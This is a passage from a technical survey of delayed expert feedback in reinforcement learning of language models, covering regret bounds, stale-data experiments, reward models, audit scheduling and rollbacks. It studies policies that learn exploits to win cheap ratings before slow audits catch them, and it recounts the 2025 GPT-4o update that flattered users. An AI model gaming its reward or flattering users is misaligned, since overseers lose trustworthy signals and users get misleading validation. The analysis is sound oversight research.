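That factor makes the bound useless for long answers. If each token of a 300-token answer is a step and the delay is 1,000 answers, the delay term drops below the largest possible loss only after about eight trillion answers. Treating the whole answer as one step removes the problem but makes $A$ the number of possible answers, which is enormous. Lancewicki and colleagues also prove a bound for environments too large to list state by state, if an action's value is a linear function of known features. In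 that bound, regret grows as $N^{3/4}$ and $D^{3/4}$. *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (2026) claims optimal square-root dependence on the number of states and episodes in tabular and linear problems.

### Shrinking late feedback

Lancewicki and colleagues' method multiplies each late loss estimate by

$$r(a)=\frac{\mu(a)}{\max\{\mu(a),\,\pi(a)\}},$$

where $\mu(a)$ is the action's probability when the learner took it and $\pi(a)$ is its probability when the result arrives. If an exploit has risen from 1% to 60%, the factor is 1/60. If it has fallen from 60% to 1%, the factor is 1.

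The factor $r$ shrinks the penalty for the rising exploit, while the importance weight multiplies it by 60, because the two corrections start from different estimates. Lancewicki and colleagues' learner already divides each loss by the action's old probability, so a single exploit with a loss of 1 counts as 100. That makes the estimate right on average, however the policy has changed since, but extremely noisy. The factor $r$ reduces the noise by shrinking the 100 to about 1.7, but it also makes the average penalty a sixtieth of what it should be.

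Lancewicki and colleagues can tolerate this bias because they prove that it is at most a constant times the distance the policy moves during the delay. That distance stays small because their learner takes small steps, and only in response to late results. If cheap feedback moves the policy a long way during the delay, the proof no longer guarantees that the bias is small.

They also add the factor to PPO. At the start of an update, it truncates the usual importance weight on an old output at 1. For late penalties, the modified PPO therefore has the drawbacks of both truncation and clipping.

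On at least four of eight simulated robot tasks, the modified PPO beat a version that used the full importance weight. It did about as well on the others, except for one very noisy task. Feedback was delayed by 100,000 time steps in runs of 5 million, and each result was an average of only five runs. The tests show that shrinking the weights can make learning from late feedback more stable, but they can't show whether it would stop an exploit that faster feedback is reinforcing, because all the feedback in them was late.

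### Adding cheap ratings

*Delayed Bandits* (Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues, 2023) studies a setting closer to that of a trainer who has both cheap ratings and expert audits. The learner sees a signal immediately after each action and the true loss $d$ rounds later. The signal can take one of $M$ values, such as a rating from one to five stars.

If each signal corresponds to a fixed distribution of losses, regret grows as $\sqrt{(K+\min\{M,d\})T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The learner can work out from old results what a five-star rating is worth, then use new ratings without waiting for their results. With two actions, five possible ratings and a delay of 1,000 rounds, this rate is about 12 times lower than $\sqrt{(K+d)T}$, the rate without signals. If the relation between signals and losses can change arbitrarily, signals don't improve on that rate.

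An exploit changes the relation between ratings and quality. Perhaps 95% of five-star answers are good at the start of training, but the share falls as the policy learns to earn five stars with confident mistakes. Old audits are then a misleading guide to what a rating means. A changing policy is less unpredictable than an arbitrary adversary, so the effect of delay may lie between the two cases. Still, ratings seem to make up for slow audits only until the policy learns to get high ratings for bad answers.

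### Auditing only a sample

Most of these bounds assume that every result arrives eventually, whereas experts can audit only a small sample. *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays* (2025) covers a learner that can keep track of only $C$ pending results at a time and loses the rest. For a fixed delay, the best achievable regret is of order

$$\sqrt{TK\left(1+\frac dC\right)+Td\log K}.$$

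If a learner chooses among 100 actions and each audit takes 1,000 rounds, experts who run 22 audits at a time can check about one round in 45. The formula gives regret only about 40% higher than if they checked every round. This is encouraging for audits, because the delay already adds so much regret that leaving most rounds unchecked adds little more. If the experts run only one audit at a time, however, they can check one round in 1,000, and regret is nearly five times as high as if they checked every round.

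The learner needs to know how likely each round was to be audited. The algorithm in *Capacity-Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2026) tracks randomly chosen rounds and weights each result by the inverse of its selection probability, so a label with a one-in-45 chance of selection counts 45 times. Experts can still audit suspicious answers more often, provided the trainer records the higher probability. If they choose audits by judgment alone, nobody can calculate the right weights.

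Most of this theory is about scores, but experts often compare two answers instead of scoring each one. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) claims to be the first to combine such comparisons with neural networks and late or missing labels.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

Regret adds up losses, so the total doesn't show whether any single loss was large. Suppose each of 1,000 independent decisions has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes is one. A regret of one over 1,000 rounds would be excellent, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is only 37%.

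Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that most algorithms with regret guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable and essentially rely on trying everything. They score a learner by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, rather than the sum of its losses, and let it ask a mentor for help. In general, the learner must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn by ordinary online methods, both the regret and the rate of asking can fall towards zero. This result doesn't extend to late audits, because advice can prevent a catastrophe only if it comes before the action.

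*Low stakes alignment* (Paul Christiano, 2021) describes the opposite case, in which continued retraining is enough. A situation is low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't matter much, so people care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The system must not be able to corrupt its own training or seize resources before retraining corrects it.

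In his formal version, $U_t(y)$ is the expected value of the future if the system produces output $y$ at time $t$ and behaves as its overseers want from then on. The largest difference that one output can make is $\rho$. The latency $k$ is the number of steps before training on the latest data can affect a decision. The aim is to lose no more than the order of

$$\rho\,k\sqrt T$$

compared with a system that behaves well throughout.

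The argument starts by splitting the total loss into the losses from single outputs. Let $y_t$ be the actual output and $y_t^*$ the good one. Since $U_t(y_t)$ already assumes good behaviour from the next step on, it equals $U_{t+1}(y^*_{t+1})$. The intermediate terms therefore cancel, leaving

$$U_0(y_0^*)-U_T(y_T)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left[U_t(y_t^*)-U_t(y_t)\right].$$

The right-hand side has the form of a regret, so an ordinary online learning algorithm with a good objective should keep it small. If the kinds of input change, the system may behave badly until retraining corrects it, but the losses in the meantime are tolerable because the stakes are low.

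Label delay increases $k$, because a learner can't train on a label before it arrives. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day, a bad answer does at most $1 of harm, and expert labels take a week. Then $k$ is at least 70,000, and the chatbot can do up to $70,000 of harm before the first correction. Getting the labels back in a day would reduce that to $10,000.

Christiano's bound is too loose for this example. It falls below the largest possible total harm only when $T$ exceeds $k^2$, which would take more than 1,300 years. He focuses on the case $k=1$, so he may not have meant the factor of $k$ to be exact. The results on delayed convex optimization put the delay under the square root. Ignoring constants, they would limit the loss to about 14% of the maximum after one year and 4% after ten.

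Both versions of the bound rely on convex losses, which are bowl-shaped, so training can't get stuck at a point that is only better than those nearby. Neural networks don't have convex losses. Christiano admits he can't prove a bound for neural networks, but he expects something similar to hold. He argues that if training can't find the best model, the same limitation also holds back the well-behaved model used for comparison.

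During training, most outputs reach nobody, so $\rho$ is close to zero and a long label delay mainly wastes computation. This no longer holds if the model can act outside its training environment. If a single answer could do $10 million of harm, shortening the delay would reduce $k$ but not $\rho$, so an expert would have to approve the answer before anyone used it.

Christiano also warns that a low-stakes world isn't necessarily a safe one. For some decisions, nobody may know for years which choice was right. Things could also get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand. If experts can't recognise the harm in an output, getting their labels sooner won't correct it.

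## Experiments on stale data in language-model training

In theory, a learner can tolerate late feedback if its policy changes little before the feedback arrives. Developers of language models have tested something close to this, because they now often train on outputs from earlier versions of the policy. In these experiments, models tolerate data a few updates old quite well, and some methods keep training stable on data more than a hundred updates old. Old penalties cause much more trouble than old rewards.

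### Why the data is stale

A language model writes one token at a time, so generating answers takes up much of the time in reinforcement learning. A synchronous system updates the policy on each batch before starting the next. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that one answer in a batch can take much longer than the others, leaving the rest of the hardware idle until it is finished.

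Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, give another reason to separate generation from training. With a 7-billion-parameter model, software built for generation produced answers 12 times as fast as a popular training library. They therefore ran the two at the same time on different processors. While the trainer updates the policy on one batch, the generator writes the next with the version of the policy it already has, so the trainer always uses answers from a policy one update behind.

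They compared this asynchronous system with a synchronous one on a chatbot task and a school mathematics task. The chatbot score is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to one written by a person. The mathematics score is the share of problems solved.

| Model and task | Before training | Synchronous | Asynchronous | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, chatbot | 31.8% | 57.2% | 57.2% | 38% |
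| Rho-1B, mathematics | 40.3% | 52.2% | 52.6% | 41% |

One update of staleness therefore did no measurable harm and cut training time by about two-fifths. Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025) report in *AREAL* that their larger asynchronous system trained up to 2.77 times as fast as synchronous ones, with equal or better final performance.

### How much staleness a model can tolerate

To test longer delays, Noukhovitch and colleagues had a small model (410 million parameters) generate $N$ batches of Reddit summaries at once and then make $N$ updates on them. The first update used fresh data, and the last used data $N-1$ updates old. Results for $N=1$ and $N=2$ were similar, but performance fell as $N$ rose to 64. At $N=64$, the model generated new data only four times in the run's 256 updates.

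PPO did best on fresh data but lost much of its advantage on stale data. A version of DPO that compares pairs of the model's own recent answers was least affected by staleness, and was the only method to learn a reasonable amount at $N=64$. Larger policies were also less affected. With a policy of 2.8 billion parameters, even the run at $N=64$ ended close to the best result. A larger reward model didn't help in the same way.

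In later experiments on mathematics and reasoning, stale data again harmed training when the trainer did nothing about it. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for 1,600 updates, and average accuracy dropped for every algorithm as the number of updates per round of generation rose from 4 to 16. *BAPO* found that staler data made training less stable and made the policy's outputs lose variety faster.

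The number of updates is a poor measure of staleness by itself, because a hundred tiny updates may change a policy less than one large one. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and the number of updates $S$ between refreshes of the policy that generates the data. They used GRPO, a relative of PPO that samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's score with the group's average. In Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the largest stable learning rate was roughly proportional to $1/S$, so a trainer who doubles the interval should halve the learning rate.

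This fits the theory, in which a learner with late results has to take small steps, so a trainer can tolerate more delay by learning more slowly. *Stable Asynchrony* does this automatically by lowering the learning rate when the effective sample size falls, and reports stable training on data up to 128 updates old.

A lower learning rate can also delay the collapse without preventing it. Among the runs that collapsed, Song and colleagues found that the number of updates before the collapse was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate. A run that collapses after 1,000 updates would last about 2,000 at half the learning rate, if that rate is still too high to be stable. The policy would have moved about as far by then, so the extra updates may not mean extra learning. A trainer who sees scores rise for longer therefore can't conclude that the run is stable.

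Stale data is still worth using. Tian and colleagues found that, with very stale data, the usual PPO limits on the probability ratio, 0.8 and 1.2, discarded much of the useful signal. Loosening them to 0 and 5 restored strong early learning, although training later collapsed. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* reports that reusing old outputs can drastically reduce computation while maintaining accuracy. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) presents a method designed for old data that matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming. The difficulty is to keep the useful signal without the updates that cause collapse, most of which are penalties.

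### Why old penalties are more dangerous than old rewards

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied a very simple method for training on old data. The trainer chooses a baseline $V$, then makes old outputs that scored above it more likely and those that scored below it less likely, without importance weights or clipping. Raising the baseline shifts the emphasis from rewards to penalties.

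As before, $\mu$ is the policy that produced the batch and $\pi$ the current policy. Let $r(y)$ be the score of output $y$, and $V^\mu$ the average score under the old policy. If each output has its own logit, the earlier formula for changes in the logits implies that, averaged over the old batch, the logit of $y$ moves in proportion to

$$\mu(y)\,[r(y)-V]-\pi(y)\,[V^\mu-V].$$

With fresh data, $\mu$ and $\pi$ are the same and the baseline $V$ cancels, leaving $\pi(y)[r(y)-V^\pi]$. It then affects only the noise in the updates, so textbooks treat it as a way to reduce noise. With old data the baseline doesn't cancel, and lowering it by $\delta$ adds $\delta[\mu(y)-\pi(y)]$ to the push, which favours outputs the old policy produced more often than the current one does. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) therefore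 both describe a lowered baseline as imitation of the older policy.

Too many penalties are dangerous because of the second term of the formula. If $V$ is below the old average, $V^\mu-V$ is positive, and the term pushes an output back down harder as it becomes more likely. Training then settles at a stable mixture. If $V$ is above the old average, the term changes sign and gives outputs that are already likely an extra push upwards. This makes them even more likely, and the process continues until a single output has nearly all the probability.

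To find where training settles when $V$ is lower than every score, set the push to zero:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\mu(y)\,[r(y)-V]}{V^\mu-V}.$$

Multiplying by $r(y)$ and adding up gives an average score of

$$V^\mu+\frac{\operatorname{Var}_\mu(r)}{V^\mu-V},$$

where the variance measures how much the old outputs' scores differ. The new policy is therefore better than the old one whenever the scores differ at all, and raising the baseline towards the old average increases the gain.

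Once $V$ is higher than some of the scores, this formula would give the outputs with those scores a negative probability. They drop to zero instead, and Arnal and colleagues prove that the policy settles at

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\max\{\mu(y)[r(y)-V]-\tau,\;0\}}{V^\mu-V},$$

with $\tau$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. The threshold $\tau$ can also eliminate good outputs if the old policy rarely produced them.

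Suppose the old policy gives an ordinary answer (score 0.6) 60% of the time, the best answer (score 1) 5% of the time and a bad answer (score 0.2) 35% of the time. Its average score is 0.48.

| Baseline | Ordinary answer | Best answer | Bad answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 60% | 5% | 35% | 0.48 |
| 0 | 75% | 10% | 15% | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 86% | 14% | 0% | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.64 |
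| 0.4 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.60 |
| 0.48 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.60 |

All of these baselines improve on the old policy, but any baseline above about 0.38 eliminates the best answer, and later rounds can't bring it back. With a baseline of 0.2, each round of generation and training doubles the ratio of best to ordinary answers, so the best answer has more than half the probability after four rounds. Very low baselines also preserve the best answer but take longer to favor it, and a baseline of 0 needs five rounds to reach the same point.

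With a baseline of 1, the best answer's score is neutral and every other score is a penalty. When training starts from the old policy, the ordinary answer still ends up with all the probability. The best answer disappears even though it is never penalised, which is another case of the squeezing effect.

Arnal and colleagues explain the asymmetry by saying that a model has less to learn from another model's failures because it might not have produced them anyway. The current policy needs no further correction for failures it has already stopped producing, but it can still benefit from copying successes it rarely achieves.

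### Tests of a lower baseline

Arnal and colleagues first tested the theory on a choice among 100 options with random scores. The old policy's average score was about 0.54. As soon as the baseline reached that average, the policy put all its probability on one option that was not the best, and repeating the process for 40 rounds did not help. Baselines just below the average, at 0.525 and 0.54, avoided this sudden failure but led to lower final scores than baselines of 0.5 or less.

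They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B on high-school mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem, each scored 1 if right and −1 if wrong. The policy that generated the answers stayed fixed for 250 updates at a time. They set each problem's baseline relative to the average score of its eight answers.

With the average as the baseline, all seven Llama runs collapsed. Seven runs with a baseline only 0.1 lower were much more stable. The lower baseline gives rewards slightly more weight than penalties. If half of the answers to a problem are right, each right answer gets a weight of 1.1 and each wrong one −0.9. Runs with baselines above the average collapsed sooner, while those with baselines far below it learned more slowly. The policy's outputs also lost variety faster with higher baselines, as the theory predicts.

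These runs used a very low learning rate, 6 × 10⁻⁸, so they may have changed the policy less than 250 updates normally would. The method also beat GRPO in speed and final accuracy, but Arnal and colleagues say a definite conclusion would need more tests. Results were more mixed in an independent comparison in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*. The lowered baseline averaged 48.4 across seven mathematics benchmarks, and GRPO averaged 46.4. The lowered baseline was ahead on four, by up to nine points, but behind on the other three (AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25). Those three have few problems, so the losses may be partly due to chance.

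Setting the baseline below the average score can reinforce wrong answers. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, their average score is −1, and a baseline of −1.1 gives each a weight of +0.1, so the update makes them slightly more likely. This probably does little harm with arithmetic mistakes, which vary from one attempt to the next. But if the policy uses the same exploit every time it meets a certain question, the update would slightly reinforce the exploit each time, even though an expert auditor had rejected every example.

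### Keeping the penalties but limiting their weight

Le Roux and colleagues argue that a low baseline throws away useful information. Their method gives old rewards full weight but shrinks the weight of an old penalty to zero as the model becomes less likely to produce the penalized output. They had Llama 3 8B write 16 solutions to each of 7,473 school mathematics problems, scored each solution 1 or −1, and trained the model in a single pass through the data without generating any more. By the end, the model was still training on solutions it had written before the first update.

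The uncorrected method, with no baseline, improved at first and then collapsed, until most of its solutions did not state an answer in the required form. PPO made little progress because most outputs soon fell outside its limits. DPO did better, and the tapered method did best. Training on the correct solutions alone was stable but ended well below the tapered method. The penalties helped mainly on harder problems, by reducing the number the model rarely or never solved.

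These experiments also show why the importance weights need an upper limit. Full weights worked as well as tapered ones under the default settings, which cap the size of each update. When Le Roux and colleagues loosened that cap and used data with 60% wrong answers, full weights made the model worse. The model gave unusable solutions 31% of the time, up from 12% before training. Tapered weights still improved the model under the same conditions.

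The next experiment seems to contradict Arnal and colleagues directly. Le Roux and colleagues varied the baseline $c$ and worked out the effective share of positive examples,

$$\tilde p=\frac{p(1-c)}{1+(1-2p)c},$$

where $p$ is the actual share. Accuracy was highest when the effective share was about 10% to 20%, so penalties had most of the weight. If half of the examples are positive, their average score is 0, and reaching that share takes a baseline between 0.6 and 0.8. If a tenth are positive, the average is −0.8 and the baseline has to be between about −0.4 and 0. In both cases the best baseline is far above the average score, which is where the method of Arnal and colleagues collapses.

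The results are compatible because uncorrected penalties and tapered penalties behave differently. An uncorrected penalty keeps its full strength even after the output has almost disappeared, so the trainer has to make penalties weaker from the start. Tapering removes each penalty once the output has become rare, so the trainer can start with strong ones. Both groups let old rewards keep their full weight, and both find that uncorrected penalties eventually ruin the policy unless something limits them.

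They also disagree about how low the baseline must be to keep training stable. Le Roux and colleagues say that it must generally be as low as the worst score, which means that no output is penalized. The theorem of Arnal and colleagues requires only that it be below the average. Both claims are correct, because the first is about logits and the second about probabilities. With a baseline between the worst score and the average, the probabilities settle down while some of the logits behind them keep growing without limit. This growth is harmless if each output has its own logit, but it might not be in a neural network, where many outputs share the same parameters. Still, the seven Llama runs with a slightly lower baseline suggest that training can tolerate it for a while.

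The tapered method looks like the better choice for a developer with plenty of old data and a reliable score, because it learns from failures as well as successes. No test here compares it directly with the lowered baseline, which is simpler and doesn't require a record of how likely each output was under the old policy.

### From old outputs to late audits

Expert audits raise a problem that these experiments don't, because an exploit can become more common while the experts are working. In the earlier invented example, experts scored exploits −1 and everything else 0. Suppose they instead give every approved output a 1, as the mathematics tests do for right answers. The table shows the average push on the exploit's log-odds when the trainer uses labels from an old batch.

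| Update | Exploit rose from 1% to 60% | Exploit fell from 60% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct push for the current policy | −0.48 | −0.02 |
| Average score as baseline | −0.02 | −0.48 |
| Baseline 0.1 below the average | −0.08 | −0.42 |
| Tapered weights, no baseline | −0.60 | −0.01 |

When the baseline is the average score, the second term of the formula is zero, so the push depends only on how common the exploit was when the policy produced the batch. The update is right for the old policy but 24 times too large or too small for the current one. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 helps a little in both cases.

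The tapered method comes close in both cases, but for the spreading exploit the penalties contribute only 0.004 of the push, the same amount as when experts gave approved outputs a score of 0. The approvals supply the rest by pulling the policy back towards outputs that the old policy usually produced. They are also much less noisy than the penalties. If experts audit ten outputs from a batch of 1,000, nearly all ten will be approvals, and nine such batches in ten will contain no audited exploit.

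This suggests that trainers should use experts' approvals as well as their penalties. But approvals of old outputs also pull the policy away from anything good it has learned since. In this example, copying the whole old batch without labels would give nearly the same push, −0.59. The experts would mainly help by telling the trainer that the behaviour that has become more common is an exploit, and that going back is worth losing any later improvements.

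The policy now uses the spreading exploit 60 times as often as when the expert saw it. The usual reason for giving old penalties less weight, that an old failure teaches little if the current policy no longer makes it, therefore doesn't apply here either. This situation was unlikely to arise in the mathematics experiments because their scores were reliable. Training on correct scores tends to make wrong answers rarer, so an old penalty is usually too strong for the current policy rather than too weak.

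Arnal and colleagues mention slow feedback as a reason to train on old data, noting that rewards can take minutes or hours for computer programs, web tasks and human judgements. Their experiments are relevant to that case because, if the trainer has no other feedback, it receives the same data whether every output waits 250 updates for its score or is scored immediately and then sits in a queue for 250 updates.

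In the experiments of Arnal, Le Roux, Song, Noukhovitch and their colleagues, an automatic checker or reward model scored every output used for training. Expert audits differ because experts label only a small sample, and the policy also learns from quick, fallible scores before those labels arrive. None of the experiments combined such scores with rare, late corrections, so a developer can't use their figures for tolerable staleness to decide how long an audit may take.

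The summarisation experiment could be adapted to find out. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained the policy on scores from a small reward model, which was itself trained on labels from a larger "gold" model that stood in for human preferences. During policy training, they used the gold model only to measure the results. A researcher could send 1% of the outputs to the gold model, hold back its labels for 10, 50 or 100 updates, and measure how far the policy learns to exploit the small model's errors in the meantime.

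## Reward models, rollbacks and waiting for the experts

When an expert labels an old output late, the label is hard to use because the policy has since changed. A developer can avoid this problem by training a reward model on the label, sending the experts newer outputs, restoring an earlier version of the policy, or holding back updates until the labels arrive. Developers have tried each of these in some form, though mostly with ordinary raters or users instead of experts.

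### Training a reward model on old labels

A reward model can apply a verdict on an old output to new outputs that resemble it. Developers usually train one on comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two outputs. If $r(y)$ is the reward model's score for output $y$, the predicted probability that the person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$\frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)}+e^{r(y_2)}}.$$

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible. A gap of 2.2 between two scores means a 90% chance that a person prefers the higher one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this formula to train programs on video games and simulated robot tasks. People compared one- to two-second clips covering less than 1% of what the programs did, and the reward model scored all of it.

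In the invented example, the exploit rises from 1% to 60% of outputs while the experts work. Suppose the trainer uses their labels to build a reward model that scores every exploit −1 and everything else 0. The trainer applies it to outputs from the current policy, so the update needs no importance weights. The average push on the exploit's log-odds is the full −0.24, compared with −0.004 from the old batch without weights.

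But a reward model needs examples of the exploit, and late audits supply only about one for every ten old batches. By contrast, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used 5,000 human comparisons to teach a model a writing style and 60,000 to teach it to summarise (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019).

An incomplete reward model can also push the policy towards the exploits it misses. Suppose it gives low scores to four-fifths of the exploits and misses the rest, which all have a more cautious tone and make up 12% of outputs. Penalties might eliminate the exploits it catches, but if cheap feedback added 0.05 to the log-odds of the cautious ones at every update, they would make up 62% of outputs after 50 updates.

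### When the policy leaves the labelled range

A reward model is most reliable for outputs similar to the ones people have already labelled, and training moves the policy away from them. Christiano and colleagues tested how much this matters by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. The resulting programs did poorly. In the game Pong, some avoided losing points but didn't score any, so they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

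The labels in this test came from the games' true scores, so rater error can't have caused the failure. Christiano and colleagues explain that a program reaches different situations as it improves, so a reward model trained only on early play captures only part of the goal.

Christiano and colleagues normally collected labels at a rate inversely proportional to the training time elapsed, so each doubling of that time brought the same number of labels. This gave the reward model a good start and still let it adapt to later play. They blame the program's irregular progress on one robot task on a contractor who departed from this schedule. That was a single run, but it suggests that the timing of labels mattered as well as their number.

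Fresh labels matter less on some tasks. Ziegler and colleagues compared policies trained on labels collected throughout training with policies trained only on labels of the original model's outputs. Human labellers preferred the fresh-label policy's summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time, but the two methods did about equally well on writing style. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks may need very little data.

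They also limited how far the policy could move from the original model $\rho$, by training it to maximise

$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}.$$

The best policy under this objective gives each output a probability proportional to $\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. If the reward model scores an exploit $\Delta$ points above everything else, the exploit's odds can grow by a factor of at most $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, however long training continues. If it starts at 1% of outputs, keeping it below 10% requires $\beta$ to be at least $\Delta/2.4$. But the same $\beta$ would also keep an excellent answer below 10% if it started at 1% and had the same advantage in score.

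### Labelling in rounds

The usual remedy for an outdated reward model is to retrain it on newly labeled outputs. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did this about once a week at the AI developer Anthropic. They had crowdworkers compare outputs from each new policy, then used the comparisons to update both the reward model and the policy. Crowdworkers rated the resulting models significantly better, and a controlled experiment with the same amount of data supported this result.

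*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that reward models become unreliable at high scores because the original model rarely produces outputs good enough to earn them. Repeated rounds of feedback fill this gap, but they are expensive and slow. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) also says that fresh data reduces the errors that come from scoring unfamiliar outputs.

Bai and colleagues used another check that doesn't require waiting for new labels. They trained separate reward models on two halves of their data, trained a policy with one and scored its outputs with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher average scores. A developer could use such a gap as a warning to pause. The check wouldn't reveal an exploit that fools the raters, though, because both halves of the data would contain the same mistake.

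Meta used weekly rounds on a larger scale. According to *Llama 2* (2023), it collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. It ran six rounds for its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that in each round Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons so far, but used only the latest batches for DPO. This seems sensible, since an old comparison can still teach a reward model which of two answers is better, while DPO directly changes the probabilities of the answers in its data.

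Labelling rounds remain common in recent work. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's chat characters. Eight came after the public launch, between July 2024 and April 2025, or roughly one every five weeks. For each version, the researchers rebuilt part of the training data from recent user conversations and tried to keep the change small enough not to overfit the reward models. In week-long tests, seven of these eight versions increased user engagement.

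The rounds evidently kept the reward models useful over many versions. But engagement is itself feedback that is easy to collect, and a flattering or manipulative answer might increase it, so this is weak evidence that rounds would catch exploits. The researchers guarded against some simple exploits by filtering out comparisons where the two responses differed too much in length or number of emojis.

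In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict human corrections such as "more to the left" and used it to adjust a robot's actions. Each adjustment moved the action further from the labelled examples and made the next prediction less reliable. They therefore collected new corrections on the adjusted actions and, where the original action was probably nearly right, limited how far the adjustments could move from it. Ziegler and colleagues had combined new labels with a limit on distance six years earlier.

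### Auditing the newest outputs

Experts can shorten the label delay without working faster if they audit the newest outputs first. Suppose trainers send 100 outputs a day to experts who can audit 80. If the experts audit them in the order they arrive, the queue grows to 600 after 30 days, and a new output has to wait seven and a half days. If they always take the newest, they can return most labels within a day, but about 20 outputs a day never get one.

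In the invented example, the experts are also most likely to find the exploit in the newest outputs. Ten random audits have about a 10% chance of finding it when it makes up 1% of outputs, 69% when it makes up 11%, and nearly 100% when it makes up 60%. The experts would therefore find it soon after it spread, though probably not before. But the skipped outputs might have contained other exploits that have since become rare and could return.

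Trainers could improve the search by computing importance weights before the audit instead of after it. The old exploits have a weight of 60 and the other old outputs a weight of 0.4, so the exploits would stand out without any expert labels. Real training also makes many good answers more likely, so a high weight would only be a reason to check an output.

More elaborate ways of choosing which examples people label don't always help. Christiano and colleagues asked people about the clips on which several reward models disagreed most, and found that on some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random. *RLTHF* (2025) repeatedly sends human annotators the examples a language model has probably mislabelled, but warns that training can overfit to the selected human labels.

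Newer outputs can also be harder to judge. *Llama 2* reports that as Meta's models improved, the share of comparisons that raters called nearly tied or uncertain rose dramatically. A near-tie gives little information about which answer to reinforce. Meta later responded by using more complex prompts in areas where the model still did poorly, and answers to those prompts presumably take longer to check.

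### Rolling back to an earlier version

If an exploit has already spread, a developer can restore a checkpoint, a copy of the policy's parameters saved before the spread. In the invented example, going back 100 updates cuts the exploit from 60% to 1% of outputs and loses a little over eight hours of training. Going back only 50 updates loses half as much training but leaves the exploit at 11%.

Rolling back to the policy that produced the audited batch also makes the experts' labels current again, so every importance weight is 1. But the trainer has to change the cheap feedback before restarting, or the exploit will be back at 60% after another 100 updates. Repeated rollbacks can also waste a lot of training. If the trainer discards 100 updates for every 500 it keeps, a sixth of all updates are lost.

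OpenAI released and later withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and could also validate their doubts, fuel their anger or encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates of the release and the withdrawal.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
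| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |

The signals that were easy to collect had favoured the update. Training had included an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI's release tests did not include an evaluation for sycophancy.

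Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before release that the model felt "slightly" off. They hadn't explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The expert testers' warning came in time, so late feedback wasn't the problem here. OpenAI gave the warning less weight than the signals that were easier to collect. The testers' general sense that something was off couldn't be used as a training label, because it didn't identify which answers to penalise, but it could have justified a delay while they looked further. OpenAI has since said it will block releases on the basis of such judgements even when user tests look good.

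The rollback was fairly quick because OpenAI still had the previous version, but about five days passed between the start of the release and the end of the rollback. The change to the model's instructions reduced the harm about a day before the rollback finished. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a few days could affect many users. A rollback can't undo advice that people have already followed. Users presumably also lost the improvements to memory and fresher data that OpenAI had intended the update to bring.

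### Holding back updates

A developer can prevent label delay by stopping updates until the experts finish. Suppose an audit takes as long as 100 updates. The trainer makes a number of updates, sends a batch to the experts and waits for their labels before continuing. The table shows how far the exploit can spread from 1% in one round, and what share of its time the trainer spends on updates.

| Updates per round | Exploit's share at the end of the round | Share of time spent training |
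|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6% | 9% |
| 20 | 2.7% | 17% |
| 50 | 11% | 33% |
| 100 | 60% | 50% |

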